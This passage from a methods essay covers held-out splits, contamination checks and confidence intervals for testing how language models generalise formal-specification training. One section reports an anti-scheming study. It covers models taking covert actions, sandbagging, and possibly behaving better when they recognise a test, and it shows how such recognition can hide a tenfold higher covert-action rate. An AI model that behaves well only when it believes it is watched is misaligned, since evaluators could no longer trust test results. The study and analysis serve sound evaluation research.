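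In the software study, by contrast, the 35B model gained the most, even though the 27B model scored higher before training. Gains ranged from 12.2 to 22.6 points. Training a larger model on Belcamino and colleagues' ten planning domains would directly test whether their model's size explains its failure in new domains.

### A written specification without a formal checker

Some rules are too vague for a program to check. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Its specification was a short English text that told models not to deceive people strategically or take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

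The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about this specification before acting, and used a model instead of a formal checker to judge their answers. They then tested the two trained models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, designed to be very different from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

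This is a much wider test than two new planning domains, and the improvement carried over to nearly all of it. But a judge's verdict is less exact than a proof, and a model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of the specification. The models' written reasoning also often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, making the models aware of a test reduced covert actions, and making them unaware increased them. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests, and more held-out evaluations of the same kind wouldn't remove this doubt.

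Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises a test, $c_1$ its rate of covert actions in those runs, and $c_0$ its rate in the others. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the remaining runs. The measured rate is 0.4%. In ordinary use, if nothing looks like a test, the rate is 4%, ten times as high. Adding evaluations doesn't correct the estimate if the model recognises them just as often.

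The same could happen with a formal checker that runs only during training and testing, if the model can tell when its output will be checked. An engineer can avoid the problem by checking every plan or controller before using it.

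## How to split tasks, scenarios and specifications so that the test answers the question

A study of transfer should start from a claim that its test could prove wrong, such as "after training on right turns, the model's left turns break fewer of the same fifteen rules". Only the task is new in this claim, and the rules stay the same. "Training on driving rules generalises" is too vague to prove wrong, because a model can improve on new manoeuvres and still fail at new junctions.

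Which claim to test depends on how people will use the model. A company that adds manoeuvres to a vehicle on known roads needs evidence about new tasks. If it plans to drive in another town, it needs evidence about new scenarios. If the rules may change, it needs evidence about new specifications, and the model's prompt has to contain the rules.

Researchers should write down their claim before they see any test results. *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of theorem proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, did this for its main claim. Otherwise, a researcher who runs eight kinds of test can report only the one that went well. If training had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one of eight independent tests would look positive 34% of the time.

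### The unit to hold out

The claim being tested determines what to hold out. Testing a claim about new problems requires holding out whole problems, and testing a claim about new domains requires holding out whole domains. Everything that comes from one such problem or domain then has to stay on the same side of the split.

Xu and colleagues followed this rule by keeping the PDDL and English prompts for each problem in the same split. If they had put a random 80% of the prompts into training, the training set would have contained the other version of about 80% of the test prompts.

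In the driving study, the unit to split by is the task. One task produces several sampled answers and many preference pairs, and all of them belong on the same side of the split. So do rewordings of the task, such as "turn right at the traffic light" and "make a right at the lights".

Grouping also changes the sample size. The test set in *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* has 4,506 proof steps from only 992 theorems. Steps from the same proof have a lot in common, so the test set provides less evidence than 4,506 unrelated steps would. For the same reason, the study does not count checks within one proof attempt as independent evidence.

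### Eight combinations of old and new

Task, scenario and specification can each be old or new, which gives eight combinations within one domain. The driving case shows how to test all eight.

Yang and colleagues name both the manoeuvre and the junction in each prompt, so every new junction also means a new prompt. Separating the two requires using "task" for the manoeuvre and "scenario" for the junction. The model could then train on right turns and on going straight at four junctions: an ordinary traffic light, a light with a left-turn signal, a two-way stop and a roundabout. Training would leave out left turns, the junction with a wide median and one pedestrian rule.

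| Task | Scenario | Specification | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Right turns at the traffic light, on the rules used for ranking |
| New | Old | Old | Left turns at the traffic light, on the same rules |
| Old | New | Old | Right turns at the wide median, on the same rules |
| Old | Old | New | Right turns at the traffic light, on the pedestrian rule |
| New | New | Old | Left turns at the wide median, on the rules used for ranking |
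| New | Old | New | Left turns at the traffic light, on the pedestrian rule |
| Old | New | New | Right turns at the wide median, on the pedestrian rule |
| New | New | New | Left turns at the wide median, on the pedestrian rule |

The eight combinations need only four groups of controllers, because the driving prompts don't include the rules. NuSMV can check the same left-turn controllers against both the ranking rules and the pedestrian rule. If the prompts included the rules, each combination would need its own group of controllers.

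### Holding out a junction and a pedestrian rule

To hold out the wide median, Yang and colleagues would have to leave it out of their merged scenario model during training and check against it separately afterward.

The choice of rule takes more care. Rule 14, which forbids going straight with a pedestrian in front, looks like a good candidate. But a car that only turns left passes it automatically, so the rule reveals nothing about the held-out task. The test needs a wider version that applies to every manoeuvre:

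$$\Box(\text{pedestrian in front} \rightarrow \text{stop})$$

The ranking also has to exclude Rule 14, because Rule 14 is the part of this wider rule that concerns going straight. The ranking then uses the other fourteen rules.

Two of those fourteen rules still mention pedestrians. Rule 1 requires the car to stop at some point after it meets a pedestrian, and rule 5 forbids a right turn when a pedestrian is on the right. If both stay in the ranking, the test shows whether the model can satisfy a new rule of a familiar kind. A researcher who wanted to test pedestrians as a new subject would remove rules 1 and 5 too. This would lose nothing about cars, since rule 9 already covers the part of rule 5 that concerns them.

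The scenario must also give the trained model a chance to break the rule. In Yang and colleagues' model of the wide median, the labels cover only two conditions, a car from the left and a car from the right. If that scenario contains no pedestrians, every controller passes the pedestrian rule, so someone has to add pedestrians to test that rule. A car that stays parked would still pass, so the test also needs a rule that requires the car to make the manoeuvre.

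Finally, one junction and one rule are a very small sample. The wide median may be easier or harder than the other junctions. Holding out each of the five junctions in turn takes five training runs and shows how much the result depends on which one is held out. Doing the same for every combination of the three manoeuvres, five junctions and fifteen rules would take 225 runs, so a random selection of perhaps twenty is more realistic.

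### What different results would mean

The table below shows six possible outcomes of such a test. The figures, all invented, give the gain in satisfaction rate over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| What the model probably learned | Nothing new | New task | New scenario | New rule | All three new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general habit, such as checking all conditions just before moving | 30 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 21 |
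| Good answers to the training prompts only | 30 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Procedures tied to the training junctions | 30 | 27 | 4 | 23 | 2 |
| The ranking rules and nothing else | 30 | 28 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| The ranking rules at the expense of others | 30 | 28 | 27 | −12 | −14 |
| A habit that survives one change but not several | 30 | 27 | 26 | 24 | 3 |

Yang and colleagues' validation tasks correspond to the "new task" column, where five of the six rows look almost the same. A good result there rules out only the possibility that the model had learned answers to particular prompts.

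Training can make a model worse at following a new rule. In the driving study's left-turn example, the trained model dropped its check for oncoming traffic, which no rule in the ranking required. Testing the model on a held-out rule about oncoming traffic would have revealed the loss.

In the last row, the model handles each change separately but not all three at once. Testing the three combinations of two of these changes would help to locate the problem. For example, if left turns at the wide median satisfy the ranking rules but break the pedestrian rule, the new manoeuvre and the new junction are not enough to explain the failure.

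### Grouped splits in theorem proving

Researchers in machine theorem proving have used grouped splits for several years, and their results show that changing what is new in a test usually changes its difficulty too.

*LeanDojo* (2023) collected 98,734 theorems from mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Such libraries often contain blocks of very similar theorems. For example, two lemmas about quaternions have the same proof. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test lemma by copying the proof from training.

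LeanDojo therefore has a second split based on premises, the earlier lemmas and definitions that a proof uses. Every test proof must use at least one premise that no training proof uses. The two quaternion lemmas rely on the same premises, so this split cannot put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

The table shows the percentage of test theorems that each method proved in one attempt of up to ten minutes. ReProver is a language model that looks up possibly useful premises before each proof step. The other method, tidy, uses fixed heuristics and is not trained.

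| Method | Random split | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| tidy | 23.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4, without further training | 29.0 | 7.4 |
| ReProver without premise lookup | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| ReProver | 51.2 | 26.3 |

Copying from training can explain only part of ReProver's 24.9-point loss on theorems with unseen premises. Tidy, which had no training to copy from, lost 18.5 points, and GPT-4 lost 21.6, so these theorems must be harder in themselves.

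Difficulty explains much less of the drop in finding premises. ReProver's trained search component ranked 38.4% of the needed premises in its top ten on the random split and 27.6% on the other split, while an ordinary keyword search fell only from 17.2% to 15.5%. The trained component probably did rely on having seen the premises before.

Later studies confirm that the type of split matters. *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization* (2025) found that a random split was relatively easy and that a split with only unseen premises was the hardest. Models also did worse on test theorems with longer proofs or more premises, but these features reflect difficulty rather than novelty.

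In *DAPS*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 randomly selected theorems with 1,000 theorems from source files kept entirely out of training. LeanHammer, an earlier system for choosing premises, found 67.3% of the needed premises for the held-out theorems and 61.1% for the random selection, although the researchers had expected the held-out files to be the stricter test. A smaller share of its suggestions was correct for the held-out theorems (28.0%) than for the random selection (35.6%). The most likely explanation is that the held-out theorems needed fewer premises, so sixteen suggestions covered a larger share of them.

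On the random selection, LeanHammer and the new DAPS system were about equally good at finding the rarest premises, but in the held-out files DAPS found 50.1% of them and LeanHammer found 39.4%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the systems on competition-style problems, where every earlier system found less than 3% of the needed premises and DAPS found 13.8%. Material from elsewhere is not always this hard. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) introduced LeanHammer and reports that it performs about as well on theorems from outside mathlib as on held-out mathlib theorems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a model trained on proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel did particularly well on a benchmark about X86 processors, which the study attributes to the benchmark's similarity to seL4.

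A study with a grouped split therefore needs a separate measure of difficulty. The simplest is to test the untrained model on both sides of the split, along with a fixed method such as tidy if one exists. A stronger check is to train another copy of the model on the held-out group, which shows whether that group is too hard for the model.

### Training, validation and test sets

The split needs at least three sets, because researchers make choices after training begins. They usually pick a checkpoint, learning rate or reward scale by looking at results on held-out tasks, which makes those results too optimistic as a final score.

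Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true satisfaction rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 held-out tasks. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 58% on average, although no checkpoint is better than another. The overestimate is smaller when all checkpoints answer the same tasks, but it doesn't disappear.

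The remedy is to make choices on a validation set and leave the test set unused until they are all final. *DeepMath* (2016), an early study of neural networks for theorem proving, did this. It used 400 of its 3,124 held-out statements to monitor training and choose a checkpoint, and kept the other 2,724 for the final evaluation. Xu and colleagues likewise chose the checkpoint with the highest validation success. The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. Tan's held-out reward, for example, fell between steps 430 and 500.

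The validation set should contain the same kind of novelty as the test set. If the claim is about new domains, validation on familiar domains will favour the checkpoint that fits those domains best. Such a study therefore needs separate domains for training, validation and testing. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), for example, took its 20 development theorems from different software projects than the theorems in its main test, so that adjustments during development could not favour the test projects.

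Researchers can open the test set only once, because if they adjust the training after a disappointing result and test again, the test set has become a second validation set. The Coq study also fixed its theorem selection rules in advance, and planned to stop the experiment if those rules could not fill both sets.

### Near-duplicates

A test problem that is absent from the training set may still have a near-copy there. *ProofEvolve* (2026) gives a workable definition for theorems: two are near-duplicates if they differ only in variable names, constants or trivial rewriting. A language model compares each test theorem with the most similar stored theorems and checks whether any is a near-duplicate or contains a proof that could be copied to prove the test theorem. Theorems that share only a topic or technique with the test theorem may stay.

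In planning, a program can check exactly whether a test problem repeats a training problem. Two Blocksworld problems are the same if renaming the blocks turns one into the other, and it can easily try all 720 ways of renaming six blocks. This check matters because there are few distinct small problems. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, which gives 156 pairs of a start and a different goal, but only 26 different problems if the names of the blocks don't matter. A training set with hundreds of three-block problems would probably include all 26. In that case, a three-block test problem would be new only if its constraints differed.

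The prompt for one test item can also reveal the answer to another. In the Coq study, the prompt for each theorem included the earlier part of its source file, which might contain the proof of another test theorem. The researchers removed such theorems, replaced each with the next eligible one in a fixed order, and inspected every prompt before starting. A planning study would have the same problem if the worked example in one prompt were also a test problem.

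### Public benchmarks and renaming

Splitting the training data carefully cannot remove what a model read during pretraining. *LeanDojo* points out that many of its proofs were on GitHub before the cut-off date for GPT-4's training data. Ferry and Blocksworld have long been public too. Such contamination usually raises scores both before and after fine-tuning, so it can hide a gain or inflate a result. It can't explain the complete failure that Belcamino and colleagues found in Rover and Briefcase, which are also public.

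The safest way to keep test problems out of the training data is to write new ones, preferably in new domains, after the model's training cutoff. Where that isn't possible, researchers can compare the model's output with the published solutions. The seL4 study did this with two measures of text similarity. Both were low and fell further as proofs became longer. This makes copying unlikely, though the model could still have learned the idea of a proof and expressed it in other words.

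Another check is to rename the actions and objects in a problem. If a model solves a problem about ferries but fails when the names change, it may have relied on familiar text. Belcamino and colleagues replaced names with codes, but they caution that codes also change how the tokeniser divides the text, which could lower the score for an unrelated reason.

Another drawback of codes is that they remove meaning that a model may properly use. A model that sees "p3" instead of "red light" can't use what it knows about red lights. A better test of memory would keep the rules but substitute other meaningful words, so that a ferry carrying cars between ports becomes a drone carrying parcels between roofs. If performance falls only with codes, the model was using the meanings of the words. If it also falls with the drone version, the model probably relied on the original text.

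### How many problems and how many domains

A result of zero still leaves room for a true rate above zero. If $n$ independent trials produce no success, the upper end of the 95% range for the true success rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is large. The 500 failures that Belcamino and colleagues report put the success rate in Rover and Briefcase together below about 0.6%, which is a firm result about those two domains. But for a claim about new domains in general, the unit is the domain, so $n$ is only 2. The share of domains in which the model would have some success could still be as high as $1 - \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 78%.

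The formula also applies to violations. After GRPO, Fan and colleagues' Qwen model broke no constraints in three domains, each tested on 50 problems. The true violation rate in any one domain could still be nearly 6%, which would be far too high for many robots.

When a test has some successes and some failures, the Wilson interval is a good choice. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

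$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In *TLA-Prover*, for example, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. They used SFT and then GRPO, with rewards from the TLC model checker. The model solved 9 of 30 held-out problems, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%.

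A version trained with DPO instead of GRPO solved 6 of 30 problems (20%, with an interval from about 10% to 37%). The GRPO version solved three more, which is too small a difference to show that GRPO is better.

Spencer and colleagues describe the 30% as roughly 3.5 times the untrained baseline of 8.6%. That baseline comes from their earlier study of 25 models, and it can't be a single score on the same 30 problems, because 2 of 30 is 6.7% and 3 of 30 is 10%. The improvement may well be real, since even the lower end of the interval is above 8.6%, but a direct comparison would require the untrained model's score on the same problems.

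Their scoring is still worth copying. To earn the top grade, a specification must pass TLC, and TLC must also find a violation after a small deliberate change to the correctness property. A property that is always true would fail this second check. All nine solved problems passed it.

Grouped test prompts make confidence intervals wider. Xu and colleagues report a 59% success rate on 200 prompts, with a 95% interval of 52.1% to 65.6%, which is what the Wilson formula gives for 200 independent trials. But each of their problems has two prompts. If the 200 prompts come from 100 problems and the two versions always succeed or fail together, the interval widens to about 49% to 68%. The right width is probably between these two, and resampling whole problems instead of prompts would give it.

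To support a broad claim about domains, a researcher should first decide what counts as failure in a domain, such as solving fewer than half of its problems. If the model then succeeds in every domain tested, the number of domains needed to rule out a failure rate above $p_0$ with 95% confidence is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Domains needed without a failure |
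|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 20% | 14 |
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 5% | 59 |

A single failure raises the number of domains needed for 10% from 29 to 46. These figures assume that the domains are a random sample of those where people will use the model, which may not be true of a collection of convenient public domains.

The same formula applies to rules and junctions. Even if Yang and colleagues held out each of their fifteen rules in turn and the model satisfied every one, it could still fail up to 18% of similar rules. To lower that figure, they would need to test more rules rather than more left turns at the same junction.

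### What to report

A reader can judge transfer only if the published results include enough detail to rule out the other explanations. A report should contain:

- The untrained model's score on every set, because a held-out set may be easy or difficult regardless of training.
- The result for each specification. An average over fifteen rules can hide a poor result on the one that protects pedestrians.
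- The rules that the model satisfied before training and breaks afterwards. A model that satisfied 9 of 15 rules and now satisfies 14 may have gained six and lost one.
- The types of error, with the order of the checks. Xu and colleagues' verifier looks for format errors first, then impossible actions, then broken constraints, so an early failure hides any later one.
- The transfer ratio with an interval, along with the four rates behind it.
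- The results of several training runs, with everything that differed between them.
- The score of a control model that learned only the output format.

Newly broken rules also affect the statistics. Suppose training makes 20 of 100 outputs pass a rule that they failed before, and makes 8 others fail. The net gain is 12 points. With $b$ newly passing outputs and $c$ newly failing ones out of $n$, the standard error of the gain is

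$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or about 5 points here, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. A report that gives only the 12 points conceals both the uncertainty and the eight new failures.

A large test set doesn't replace repeated training. Belcamino and colleagues considered single runs sufficient given the size of their test sets. With 1,000 test problems, their average of 82.9% is accurate to within about 2.3 points for that trained model, but another training run could produce a rather different model. Repeated runs also have to differ in ways that could affect the results. Yang and colleagues averaged their training curves over five runs and attributed the small variation to the fact that only the order of the data changed. Repeating the process with newly sampled answers would be a stricter test.

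The format control matters most when the untrained model can barely produce a readable answer, as with Xu and colleagues' smallest model. To build the control, a researcher could train the same model with the same reward for every readable output. The model would then learn the format without any extra reward for reaching the goal or obeying the constraints. SFT on random but readable plans would be a worse control, because it would also teach the model to plan badly.

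The format control can change the conclusion. In an invented example, an untrained model scores 0% on all tasks, and full training raises it to 90% on training tasks and 45% on held-out tasks, for a transfer ratio of 0.5. If the format control scores 30% on both sets, subtracting that score leaves gains of 60 points on training tasks and 15 on held-out tasks, and the ratio falls to 0.25.
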